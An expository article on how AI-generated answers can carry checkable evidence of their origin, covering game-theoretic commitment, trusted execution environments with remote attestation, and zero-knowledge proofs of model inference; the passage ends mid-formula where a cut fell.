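# Attesting that an AI report came from a certified pipeline

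## Commitment, evidence and the parts of an AI reporting pipeline

An attested AI report is an answer from an AI system that comes with checkable evidence of what produced it. The evidence can be a processor's signed statement about the software it is running, or a mathematical proof that a particular model computed the answer. Both are meant to let people who cannot inspect an operator's computers check something about what happens on them.

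Suppose a shop's website has an AI adviser. A buyer asks whether a certain vacuum cleaner is any good, and the adviser recommends it. A certificate under the answer names a well-known model and carries the signature of a company that has examined that model. The buyer's browser can quickly check the signature, but she wants to know whether the adviser would have warned her about a bad cleaner. The model's name is weak evidence that it would have, because the shop writes the adviser's instructions, picks the product information it works from, and earns money on the sale whether the cleaner is good or bad.

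In game theory terms, the shop is the sender, the buyer is the receiver, and the fact she cares about (good or bad) is the state.

### What goes into a report

Everything that turns a question into an answer makes up the pipeline. As a function:

report = f(weights, code, system prompt, documents, question, random seed)

| Argument | What it is | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a model acquires in training | The developer, or the operator if it fine-tunes the model |
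| Code | The software that runs the model, with its tools, sampling settings and output filters | The operator or its cloud host |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede every question | The operator |
| Documents | Product pages, test results and reviews that the software fetches | The operator picks the collection; suppliers and reviewers write much of it |
| Question | What the buyer types | The buyer |
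| Random seed | The number that settles the model's random choices among possible next words | Whoever runs the server |

The buyer controls one of the six arguments, and the certificate in the example covers another, the weights. A certifier could examine more of them. Because "certified pipeline" can mean anything from the weights alone to all six arguments, it matters which parts a given certificate names.

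The state is not an argument of f at all. Whether the cleaner is good reaches the report indirectly, mostly through the documents (a test result, a rate of returns), and sometimes through the shop's own knowledge, if someone there edits the prompt after reading the returns data. To get from the pipeline to what the buyer cares about, hold the weights, code, prompt and question fixed, let the documents vary with the state as they do in practice, and draw the seed at random. Each state then gives each possible report some probability:

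π(report | state) = the probability that f yields this report when this is the state

Economists call the rule π an information structure. A buyer who knew π could work out how much a recommendation is worth. A certificate about the weights fixes only one of the inputs to π.

### Hashes, signatures and two kinds of commitment

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits whether the input is a weights file of several hundred gigabytes or a one-line prompt. *Hash Functions*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, says an approved function should make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash, or to find an input that produces a randomly chosen hash. A certifier can therefore publish the hash of the weights it examined, and anyone who holds a file can check whether it is the same file, though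 not whether the model is any good.

A digital signature ties a piece of data to the holder of a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, signatures let the recipient detect changes to the data, identify the signer, and prove to a third party who signed. A signature does not make the signed statement true, and it verifies whether or not the certifier was careful.

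Signatures also rely on certain mathematical problems being hard, and in 2026 AI systems weakened some signature schemes. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the company's agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the resources needed to forge signatures under old 1024-bit RSA keys, though keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, though no production system was at risk. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that unreleased models had found further weaknesses, but did not name the algorithms. The newsletter BagheeraAltered (2026) adds in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* that both companies see no immediate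 threat to the public but will move their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027. This changes little for a buyer checking a certificate today. It matters more for attestations kept as evidence for years, because a person who later learns to forge a signature can also backdate it.

The third tool is the cryptographic commitment, which lecture notes from Stanford compare to a locked, opaque box. Alice puts a value in the box and hands it to Bob. Bob cannot see the value, so the scheme is "hiding". When Alice later sends the key, Bob can find only the value she put there, so the scheme is also "binding". A simple way to commit to a value is to hash it together with a random string. Another set of Stanford notes explains that the random string is necessary because the value alone may be too easy to guess. If the shop published a bare hash of "good" or "bad", the buyer could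 hash both words herself and compare.

Commitment without the adjective "cryptographic" is a game theory term, meaning that a sender has tied itself to an information structure before learning the state. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) warn readers of *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* not to confuse the two, and they also show how cryptographic commitment can produce the game-theoretic kind. In their simplest example, a seller seals a price in a cryptographic commitment, and the buyer then states the most she would pay. If the sealed price is no higher than her figure, the sale goes through at that price. Otherwise the seller proves that the sealed price is higher and reveals nothing more.

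The older way to arrange this is to use a trusted go-between, but the go-between can break that trust. Canetti and colleagues retell the story of how Goethe left a secret reserve price with his lawyer, who leaked it to the publisher.

In the sealed-price scheme, the seller commits to a price cryptographically, and each outcome comes with a proof that it follows from that price. The seller can be punished if a proof is missing or fails. Without the proofs, the commitment would constrain the seller much less. For example, a shop could publish a sealed copy of a scrupulous system prompt and then answer its customers using a different one. The commitment would still prevent the shop from claiming that it had sealed some other text, but it would not affect what the adviser recommends.

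### One product, three kinds of communication

The value of commitment depends on what the sender could do without it. Suppose the sender is a shop selling a product that is good with probability 0.3, and both the shop and the buyer know this probability. The buyer gains as much from buying a good product as she loses from buying a bad one, so she buys if she thinks the probability that it is good is at least 0.5. Without advice, her estimate stays at 0.3 and she doesn't buy. The shop wants the sale whether or not the product is good. The numbers come from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), where the sender is a prosecutor who wants a conviction and the receiver is a judge.

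Suppose first that the adviser's words are free to send, prove nothing and bind nobody. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) gives the standard analysis of this case, known as cheap talk. In its model, the sender may convey some information, but only coarsely, in effect reporting which range the truth falls in. The shop cannot convey even that much. If some form of words persuaded buyers, the shop would use it for every product, so hearing it would leave the buyer's belief at 0.3. No form of words therefore persuades, and the shop sells nothing. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2025) gives this as the only equilibrium outcome.

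The outcome is better if the shop can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. In this game, called verifiable disclosure, a message must contain the truth but not necessarily the whole truth (Titova and Zhang 2025, *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*). A shop with a good product proves that it is good and makes the sale. A shop with a bad product can only be vague, and a buyer who knows that any seller of a good product could have proved it concludes that the product is bad. As under full disclosure, 30% of products sell, all of them good. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two extremes of a continuum, with actual communication often somewhere between.

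Bayesian persuasion starts at an earlier point. Before the state is known, the sender picks an information structure, the receiver sees which one, and the sender then has to report whatever comes out of it. The shop's best choice is to recommend every good product and 3/7 of the bad ones. The arithmetic is short:

probability of a recommendation = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6

probability of "good" after a recommendation = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

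A recommendation puts the buyer exactly at her threshold, and she buys. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that ties are broken in the sender's favor; a cautious shop would recommend slightly fewer bad products.) Without a recommendation, she knows the product is bad. The shop therefore sells 60% of the time, even though the buyer fully understands what it is doing.

No certificate or proof can raise the probability of a sale above 0.6. A rational buyer's beliefs must average out to the 0.3 she started with, and she buys only when her belief is at least 0.5, so the probability of a sale times 0.5 can be at most 0.3.

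| Per 1,000 products | Sold | Of which bad | Good bought minus bad bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verifiable disclosure | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Bayesian persuasion | 600 | 300 | 0 |

Commitment doubles the shop's sales compared with full disclosure, but leaves the buyer no better off than having no adviser (last column). The rule a sender commits to need not be honest, so even if attestation did give the shop commitment, buyers would still have reason to ask what it had committed to.

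### Why the rule does not hold itself up

Suppose the shop sees the product before it speaks and is free to depart from the rule. If the product is good, the rule calls for a recommendation and the shop is happy to give it. If the product is bad, the rule withholds the recommendation 4 times in 7, and each time the shop loses a sale, because buyers who trust the rule buy whenever they see a recommendation. The shop would therefore recommend every bad product too. Buyers would work this out, a recommendation would leave their belief that the product is good at 0.3, and sales would fall back to zero, so the shop itself loses from being free to change its mind.

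*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) studied commitment in a laboratory experiment with New York University students. A ball was drawn from an urn containing one red ball and two blue ones. The sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red, and the receiver earned $2 for a correct guess. Senders first announced a rule for what message to send for each colour, then saw the ball and could privately revise the rule for that colour. In one version, the announced rule generated the message 80% of the time and the revised one the rest. Informativeness, measured as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make, averaged 0.43 for the announced rules and 0.02 for the revised ones, so senders mostly dropped their promises when they could. Receivers took this into account, and their guesses hardly responded to the announced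 rule when it governed only 20% of messages.

The model behind the experiment can also be used to calculate how reliably the shop must follow its announced rule. Suppose it follows the rule with probability ρ and recommends everything the rest of the time. Even if the rule never recommends a bad product, bad products are still recommended with probability 1 − ρ, and the buyer follows recommendations only if that probability is at most 3/7. So ρ must be at least 4/7, or about 57%, before the shop sells anything. Above that point, the shop can recover the full 60% by announcing a stricter rule than it intends to deliver in practice. At ρ = 0.8, it announces that it will recommend 2/7 of bad products, and its lapses raise the actual share to 3/7. Imperfect enforcement may therefore be good enough for the shop, provided that buyers know roughly how imperfect it is.

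Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that their commitment assumption is strong. In every case where they think it roughly holds, something outside the conversation binds the sender. US prosecutors, for example, have a legal duty to hand over evidence that favours the accused, and leading medical journals consider only trials whose design was publicly registered before the first patient enrolled. An attestation scheme would have to bind the AI adviser in the way that registration binds the researchers running a trial.

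A rule that involves chance is also hard to verify from a single report. Kamenica and Lin prove that, outside a negligible set of cases, a sender gains from commitment if and only if its best rule involves randomising. The shop's rule does, since it treats identical bad products differently. (Without randomness, a committed shop would fall back on full disclosure and its 30%, which still beats cheap talk.) The 3/7 rule sometimes recommends a bad product and a recommend-everything rule always does, so one such recommendation doesn't reveal which rule the shop used. In an AI pipeline, the randomness might come from the random seed or from which reviews the software happens to fetch, and a buyer who has only one answer sees neither.

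### Four claims an attestation might support

"The answer came from a certified model" can stand for at least four different claims.

1. *This model exists.* A certifier examined a file with a certain hash and signed a statement about it. A hash and a signature are enough to establish this. The shop can display the certificate while running something else.

2. *This run happened.* The named weights, with the named code and perhaps the named prompt, produced this very text. Signed hardware statements and zero-knowledge proofs (proofs that a computation was correct which reveal nothing else about its hidden inputs) aim at this claim.

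3. *This policy is always used.* The shop runs the same pipeline for every product and every buyer. It does not swap the prompt when a bad product comes up, and it does not rerun the adviser until it likes the answer. A promise about one run does not cover this. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who is bound to one public experiment and stays free to conduct others in private, and show that suspicion about those others can cost the sender part of what commitment would have earned it.

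4. *The policy's reports depend on the truth in this way.* The pipeline recommends all good products and 3/7 of bad ones, for instance. This is a statement of π itself, and nobody can get it by inspecting the weights alone, because the prompt and the documents shape π too.

The running example puts numbers on the differences. If the adviser recommends every good product and a share x of bad ones, a recommendation should move the buyer to

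0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

which is 1 when x is 0, 0.5 when x is 3/7, and 0.3 when x is 1. Flawless proof that this run happened leaves x anywhere in that range, so the buyer may be looking at a certainty or at nothing. Proof that the shop always uses one policy does not narrow the range either, since the policy could be to recommend everything in stock. And an audit that measured x at 3/7 last spring is of no help to her if the shop has rewritten the prompt since. To justify a belief of 0.5 she needs the last two claims together: tests against products of known quality can speak to how reports depend on the truth, but it takes something that covers every run to show that the shop still uses the pipeline that passed them.

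## How a chip signs for the code that produced a report

A shop can display a certificate for one model and run another, so a buyer who wants to know which model answered her needs evidence about the shop's computer. The shop's software can't provide that evidence, because whoever controls a machine can make its software print anything. Remote attestation instead uses a signing key inside the processor that the owner can't access.

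The processor also has to prevent the owner from accessing the program it signs for. It does this with a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two of the main TEEs used in AI, isolate a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that it never releases, so an owner who copies the memory gets only ciphertext. Nitro Enclaves do a similar job in Amazon's cloud.

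### From the factory to the reference value

Suppose the shop runs its adviser in a TEE and the buyer's browser checks it. In outline, there are six steps.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a different secret into each chip. The chip's private signing key depends on this secret, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key. On AMD's chips the key also depends on the firmware version, so a chip with old firmware cannot sign as an updated one.
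2. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware hashes what it loads. The result is the measurement.
3. The browser sends a nonce, a fresh random value. Without one, the shop could save a statement from a day when it ran the approved software and replay it later.
4. The chip signs a statement that contains the measurement, the machine's security settings and a short data field. The program inside the TEE fills this field, and the nonce goes there.
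5. The browser checks the signature with the chip's public key, then checks the certificate for that key, and so on up to a root certificate from the manufacturer.
6. The browser compares the measurement with the reference value, which is the measurement that the approved software produces. If the shop has changed a single measured byte, the two differ.

The object that the browser receives in step 5 is therefore

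statement = Sign(chip's key; measurement, settings, data)

The settings matter because a correct measurement gives little assurance if the owner can attach a debugger and look inside. *Remote Attestation*, a page from Cohere, an AI company that sells attested model hosting, lists a check that debugging is off. Checks on firmware can be looser. In *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents a research prototype of an attested AI service, the client accepts a processor whose security status is "OutOfDate".

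A computer starts in stages, so the measurement usually builds up in stages too. The hardware keeps a register and updates it each time a new component loads:

new register = Hash(old register, Hash(component))

Firmware loads first, then the core of the operating system, then everything else. Software that loads later can add to the register but cannot set it back to an approved value, because that would require finding an input that hashes to that value.

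A TEE's certificate chain ends at Intel for TDX, at AMD for SEV-SNP, and at Amazon for Nitro. Amazon also runs the cloud, so a buyer relying on Nitro has to trust one company for both the hardware and the hosting.

### Who does the checking

The standard terms come from *RFC 9334*, published by the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence against a policy, and the relying party uses the result to decide, for example, whether to believe an answer. In the six steps above, the browser is both verifier and relying party. Someone has to keep the list of reference values and acceptable firmware up to date, and relying parties often leave that to a specialist.

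The document describes two models for checking the evidence. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and passes it to a verifier. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result, and shows that result to any relying party that asks.

Cohere uses both. On AMD machines, a program on the customer's premises sends the nonce and checks the processor's evidence itself, though it relies on NVIDIA to check the graphics chip's measurements. On Intel machines, the deployment gets a signed token from Intel Trust Authority, Intel's attestation service, and the customer's program checks Intel's signature.

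With a passport, Intel's service, not the customer, chooses the nonce, so the customer relies on the token's expiry time as assurance that the evidence is recent. Cohere's tokens last a few minutes. A customer who doubts the service can ask Intel for proof that it ran unmodified code inside SGX, an older Intel TEE. That proof also comes from Intel chips, so it protects against a rogue operator at the service but not against a flaw in Intel's root keys.

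### Adding the graphics processor

Large models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs). These are separate chips, so a statement from the main processor alone would not cover them.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on designing such services, describes two ways to include the GPU in the protected environment. ("Inference" means running a trained model to get answers.) The GPU can have its own TEE features, or the main processor's TEE can take control of an ordinary GPU and block all other access to it. According to the paper, the second method is not fully secure because data travel to the GPU unencrypted.

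NVIDIA builds TEE features into its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. A Hopper GPU such as the H100 produces its own signed statement, which a verifier checks against certificates from NVIDIA. The GPU exchanges data with the virtual machine over an encrypted link. OpenPcc pairs one H100 with an Intel TDX processor. The virtual machine collects a statement from each chip and sends both to Intel Trust Authority, which returns a single token covering both. The client then checks that the GPU is the expected type, that it started securely with debugging off, and that its measurements match.

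GPU measurements cover firmware and drivers, but not the neural network, because the GPU handles the weights as ordinary data. The GPU's statement can therefore rule out a tampered GPU, but not a substitute model running on a genuine one.

The statement is more complicated when a model needs several GPUs. *OpenPcc* ties one processor statement to one GPU statement, and does not specify how a token should describe a model spread over several attested GPUs. NVIDIA has a scheme for Hopper systems that covers the GPUs and the switches between them, but it works only when all the GPUs come from one vendor.

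### How the weights get measured, or don't

The measurement of an AI service often doesn't include the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the program inside the TEE to be a generic loader, which fetches encrypted weights after launch, decrypts them and runs them. Such a program contains no secrets, so anyone can inspect it, and it rarely needs to change. But its measurement is the same whichever model it loads, so a shop using such a loader could switch to a cheaper model and the buyer's check would still pass.

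Encrypting the weights helps the model's owner more than the buyer. In the design Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketch, the TEE sends a key server its signed statement, which contains a new public key. The server checks the statement and returns the decryption key in a form only this TEE can read. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a similar exchange, in which the weights stay encrypted until attestation succeeds. The owner then knows that its weights will run only inside approved code, but the buyer still doesn't know which weights that code has loaded.

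*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains how to extend the chain to the weights. In its design, the hardware measures the core of the operating system, its startup settings and a small initial file system. That file system contains a program that verifies the disk. The disk holds the inference program, which hashes the weights and makes sure that a given model name always goes with the same hash. Each link checks the next, so a change anywhere either alters the hardware measurement or makes a later check fail.

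Anyone can compute the right hash for an open model. For a secret one, Cai and colleagues treat the model's name as an alias for a fixed hash, so outsiders can tell that nobody has changed the weights even though they can't see them. This is more useful if a certifier has tested the model and published its hash, because the buyer's software can then compare the published hash with the attested one.

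Weights can also change after the program has loaded them. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, mentions a weight-update route in SGLang, an open-source serving program that the provider NEAR AI runs inside its TEEs. Anyone who relies on a hash taken at startup has to check the code to make sure that such routes are closed or that the program also hashes the new weights.

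### Tying one answer to the statement

A valid statement describes a machine, but it doesn't show that the machine produced the text on the buyer's screen. The shop could use one machine running the certified pipeline for attestation and answer its customers from another, so something has to link the text to the attested machine.

The direct way is to have the chip sign for every answer. The program computes

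d = Hash(nonce, input, output)

and puts d in the data field of the signed statement. On Intel's and AMD's chips this field is only 64 bytes long, enough for a hash but not for the text. The buyer recomputes d from the question and answer in front of her and compares. The input has to be there because otherwise the shop could ask the model to write an advertisement for the vacuum cleaner, then present the result as its reply to "Is this any good?". It also has to be everything the model received, including the shop's instructions, which the buyer normally can't see.

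It is cheaper to have the chip sign for a key. When the program starts, it generates a key pair inside the TEE and puts a hash of the public key in the data field. The private key never leaves the TEE, and the program uses it to sign each answer:

data = Hash(nonce, public key)

signature = Sign(program's key; Hash(input, output))

The buyer's software checks the chip's statement once, then checks only an ordinary signature on each answer. 0G, a company that runs a network of AI providers, creates its signing keys this way and binds them to statements from both the processor and the GPU.

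OpenPcc's timings show how much sharing one statement can save. A full attestation takes about 2,032 milliseconds once the system has warmed up, including calls to Intel's and NVIDIA's online services, and the client's own checks take about 1.5 milliseconds. If N requests share one attestation, then

time per request = 2,032/N + 1.5 milliseconds

This comes to about 22 milliseconds per request over 100 requests and 3.6 milliseconds over 1,000. If the service repeated the whole procedure for every answer, each would take two seconds longer.

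OpenPcc and Cohere use the attested key for encryption. The client encrypts its question so that only the attested program can read it, and the reply comes back encrypted too. OpenPcc encrypts both with a secret key that the client and the program share. The client can be confident that the reply came from the program, since nobody else has the key. But it can't prove this to a third party, because it could have written and encrypted the reply itself.

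When a shop rents its model from an AI company, the client is the shop's server, not the buyer. The shop may have excellent evidence of what the model answered, but the buyer has only the shop's word. She needs a signature she can check herself. Phala, a smaller provider, advertises signed receipts on its page *Private Inference*. Every Cohere response comes with an attestation certificate that confirms the policy, processor, GPU and software.

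### What a verifier may conclude

Suppose that every check succeeds and the attested key has signed both the question and the answer. The verifier may then conclude that

*a program with this measurement, in a genuine TEE with these settings, signed this output as its response to this input.*

Even this assumes that the manufacturer's keys are still secret and that the isolation works, but attackers have sometimes obtained such keys and broken such isolation. Cai and colleagues say the method moves trust from the provider's honesty to the hardware manufacturer's integrity.

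The conclusion is also about a program, but the buyer wants to know about a model. A program that ignored the question and always returned "Highly recommended" could sign its answers too, and if the shop also supplied the reference value, every check would succeed. To draw a conclusion about the model, someone has to know that this program signs only what the certified weights produce. They have to read the code to know that, because a measurement is only a few dozen bytes and doesn't show what the code does.

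Pattern Labs and Anthropic identify two requirements. First, the parties must be able to audit the source code. It may be public, or only the model's owner and the hosting company may share it, in which case users cannot audit it. Second, the program that runs must match that source. If one party controls the build, the others cannot be sure that it added nothing. The most thorough remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the source and get an identical file, and therefore the same measurement. Without one, auditors can use tools that compare the finished program with its source, or everyone can use a program that an independent group has built and checked.

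Few services meet this standard. OpenPcc compares six earlier designs and finds none that lets an outsider rebuild a complete service from source and confirm its measurement. Apple puts its service's software images in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can alter without detection, but publishes only part of the source. In the same comparison, OpenPcc rates its own design as fully reproducible, although its prototype boots from a Debian Linux image that is not. The paper leaves both the reproducible build and the transparency log to future work.

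Cohere says its code is open and reproducibly built. It publishes the reference values as signed releases, and on AMD machines the customer's software accepts a release only if its signature ties it to a public log. A customer can rebuild the software and compare the result with the reference values, or rely on someone who has. Few people may have done so. Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software behind Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, three small providers of attested inference. Volunteers have done most of the checking since.

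A company that wants to keep its code secret can let an auditor read it in private and sign its measurement. Attestation then shows that the running program is the one the auditor approved, and the buyer has to trust the auditor as well as the chip maker.

### What it costs in speed

Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion weights, on one H100 with and without TEE protection.

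| Requests at once | Wait for first token, without and with TEE | Tokens per second, without and with TEE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 ms, 71 ms (9.2% longer) | 117, 99 (15.4% fewer) |
| 64 | 68 ms, 79 ms (16.2% longer) | 971, 943 (2.9% fewer) |

The bottom right figure matters most to a provider, which serves many customers at once and charges by the token.

OpenPcc used the same size of model and the same type of GPU, with 16 combinations of prompt length and batch size. Compared with the same service with its protections off, the median wait for the first token was 6.73% longer, and the median loss of generation speed was 3.78%. The wait for the first token grew most, by 28.9%, with a single prompt of 32 tokens, because the GPU has so little work to do that the fixed overhead makes up more of the wait. With 64 prompts of 1,024 tokens each, the wait grew by less than 1%.

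These measurements give little direct evidence about the largest models. OpenPcc cites earlier work on the H100 that found a slowdown for data crossing the encrypted link, but little overhead for computation inside the GPU. A bigger model does more computation for each byte that crosses, which should make the relative slowdown smaller. But the biggest models don't fit on one GPU, and every link between GPUs may need protection too.

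The alternatives for keeping prompts private are much slower. OpenPcc cites a system called THOR, which computes directly on encrypted data, so users don't have to trust a TEE. But THOR produces only about 0.2 tokens per second.

### Who offers attested inference

According to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post, Apple, Google and Meta run services of this kind in production, but users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and abuse-monitoring systems, among others.

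Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs on Apple's own chips, and Apple issues the certificates. OpenPcc objects that the company running the service a user wants to check also vouches for the hardware. It makes the same objection to Google's Private AI Compute, which combines AMD processors with Google's own AI chips. However, the paper's comparison table credits Google with separating the two roles. Google publishes neither the source code nor the finished program.

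Cohere sells attested hosting to businesses under the name Model Vault Encrypted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on November 25, 2026, that a small group of customers had begun testing Private Inference, which isolates their data while the model runs. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reports that the product is in alpha and has no published price. Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes the hardware as "attested confidential environments" and has given no date for general release.

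Anthropic's white paper with Pattern Labs sets out design principles but doesn't offer a service. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a different protection for businesses, also described by 凤凰网, that keeps customers' data in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys.

Smaller providers such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice use TEEs to stand out from their competitors. Miller estimates that TEE providers together handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass each day through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Phala handled 40 to 75 billion of those tokens a day until November 11, 2026, when OpenRouter disconnected it over a security breach.

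Nearly all of this is meant to keep prompts private. OpenPcc grades services on seven properties, including encryption, data deletion and anonymity, but none of the seven is the model's identity. A hospital that sends patient records to an AI company mainly needs to know that the code won't leak them, and it can get that assurance from a generic loader, whichever weights the loader runs. The vacuum cleaner buyer has typed nothing secret and wants to know which model answered her.

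For her purposes, the best of these designs is the prototype from Cai and colleagues, the only one that explicitly checks the weights. Cohere says it measures firmware, the operating system, inference software, container policy and GPU drivers, but doesn't list weights. Apple's log identifies software images, and OpenAI presents its test as protection for customers' data. They could all prove a model's identity to the user without new hardware if the measured program hashed the weights it loads and included that hash in the data it signs.

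## Zero-knowledge proofs that a given model computed the answer

A provider can show which weights produced an answer by attaching a mathematical proof, which requires no special chip. The buyer's software checks the proof by arithmetic, so it doesn't matter who owns the provider's machines or what else runs on them. Until recently, such proofs were practical only for very small models. In November 2026, Anthropic and MoonMath.ai published provers for models with 400 billion and 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). A proof still takes at least 40 times as much computation as the answer.

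### The protocol

Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, describes the usual procedure. In outline, it has five steps.

1. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights.
2. A user sends a question, and the provider runs the model.
3. The provider turns the run into equations. It lists the numbers that came up along the way, and each equation ties some of them to earlier ones ("this number is the sum of those products"). The equations hold over a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Arithmetic wraps round at p, as hours on a clock wrap round at 12.
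4. The provider computes a short proof that all the equations hold.
5. The user's software checks the proof against the commitment, the question and the answer. It never sees the weights.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, the MoonMath.ai paper, writes the claim as

y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the answer, W the committed weights, x the text that the model received and r the random seed. F is a fixed, public function.

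The proof system should have three properties. *Completeness* means that if the claim is true and the provider follows the protocol, the check succeeds. *Soundness* means that no provider with realistic computing power can get a false claim past the check, except with a tiny probability. *Zero knowledge* means that the user learns nothing from the proof except that the claim is true. Formally, this requires that someone without the weights could produce a convincing imitation of everything the user sees.

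Sable is sound but not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a few numbers from an encoded copy of the weights, and Solberg calculates that a client could reconstruct every weight after about 19,000 proofs. This is harmless if the weights are already public, but it would expose a company's secret weights.

### Why checking is cheaper than computing

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. If the provider reports C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B, recomputing it in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications of single numbers. Freivalds' check takes fewer. The verifier picks a random vector v, computes Bv and then A(Bv), and compares the result with Cv.

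For example, take

A = [1 2; 3 4]  B = [5 6; 7 8]  C = [19 22; 43 50]

with a semicolon between rows, and let v = (1, 2). Then Bv = (17, 23) and A(Bv) = (63, 143), which is also Cv. If the provider changes the 50 in C to 51, Cv becomes (63, 145) and the check fails. The choice v = (1, 0) would have missed the error, because it multiplies the altered entry by zero.

Such bad luck is rare if the entries of v are random numbers from a large field. When C is wrong, the matrix D = C − AB has a nonzero entry somewhere, and the check misses the error only if Dv = 0. Pick a row of D with a nonzero entry, and fix every entry of v except the one that this entry multiplies. Of the p possible values for the remaining entry of v, exactly one makes the row add up to zero. So

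probability that a wrong C passes ≤ 1/p

Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and a second random vector would square the probability.

The check needs three matrix-vector products, or 3n² multiplications. For n = 5,120, the width of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B, that is 79 million multiplications instead of 134 billion. Wang uses a closely related check that replaces v with powers of a single random number.

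The provider has to commit to C before it learns v, or it could choose an error that passes the check. In a live exchange, the verifier waits for C and then picks v. A proof sent with an answer has to be produced without the verifier's input, so the provider instead hashes everything it has committed to so far and uses the output as its random numbers (the Fiat–Shamir transform). A cheating provider can then retry in private until it gets numbers that let a false proof pass, and Q attempts can raise its chance of success by a factor of up to Q. A chance of 1 in 2.1 billion per attempt is therefore far too high. Sable draws its random numbers from larger fields and reduces that chance to 2⁻¹⁰³, so even 2⁸⁰ attempts would succeed with a probability of at most about 1 in 8 million.

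A client can also use random checks of this kind directly. In *Maverick* (2026, unrelated to Meta's model of that name), the client multiplies each weight matrix by a secret random vector in advance, keeps the results and deletes the weights. The server then does no work beyond running the model. But the client must have had the weights at some point, so a buyer can't use this method to check a company's secret model.

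### The sum-check protocol

A verifier needs the provider's help to check a product with weights it can't see. The sum-check protocol lets a provider prove the sum of a long list of numbers while the verifier looks at a single value.

Take the list 3, 1, 4, 5, which adds up to 13. Label the four positions (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and define

g(x₁, x₂) = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₁x₂

which gives the right number at each position. It also has a value at every other pair of numbers in the field, and the protocol depends on these extra values.

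In round 1, the provider sums g over both values of x₂, leaving x₁ open, and sends the result, s(X) = 4 + 5X. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 4 + 9 = 13. It then picks a random number, say 6, and computes s(6) = 34.

In round 2, the provider has to show that g(6, 0) + g(6, 1) = 34. It sends t(X) = 9 + 16X. The verifier checks that t(0) + t(1) = 9 + 25 = 34, picks another random number, say 2, and computes t(2) = 41.

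*Final check.* The verifier looks up g(6, 2), which is 41.

A provider that claimed a total of 14 would have to send a different line in the first round, since the true one gives 13. Two different lines cross at most once, so at a random point the false line almost certainly gives a false value. The provider then has to defend that value in the next round, and so on until the final check exposes it. With n rounds and polynomials of degree d,

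probability that a false sum passes ≤ nd / (size of the field)

The number of rounds grows very slowly, because each one halves the list. A sum of 8,192 terms takes 13.

Each entry of a matrix product C = AB is a sum of this kind. The verifier picks a random point, and sum-check reduces the provider's claim about the whole of C to a claim about one value of A and one value of B. In a language model, A usually comes from an earlier step of the computation, so the claim about it becomes the next thing to prove, and the proof works backwards from the answer to the question. B holds weights, so the provider proves that the claimed value of B matches the commitment it published. In Sable, the commitment is a tree of hashes over the weights after an error-correcting code has expanded them to twice their length. The encoded versions of two different sets of weights differ in many places, so a few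 random samples are enough to tell them apart.

### Lookup arguments, and why softmax costs so much

Sum-check works on polynomials, and some steps in a language model are nothing like polynomials. The main one is softmax, which the model uses in its attention layers to decide how much each token (a word or piece of a word) should draw on each earlier one. It turns a row of scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

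share of token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

Provers handle the exponential with a table that lists the possible inputs and their correct outputs. They then use a lookup argument to prove that every input-output pair used in the run appears in the table.

Suppose for simplicity that the table entries are single numbers and that the run used 2, 3 and 2. LogUp, the lookup argument in Sable, compares two sums of fractions:

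1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 2) = 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3)

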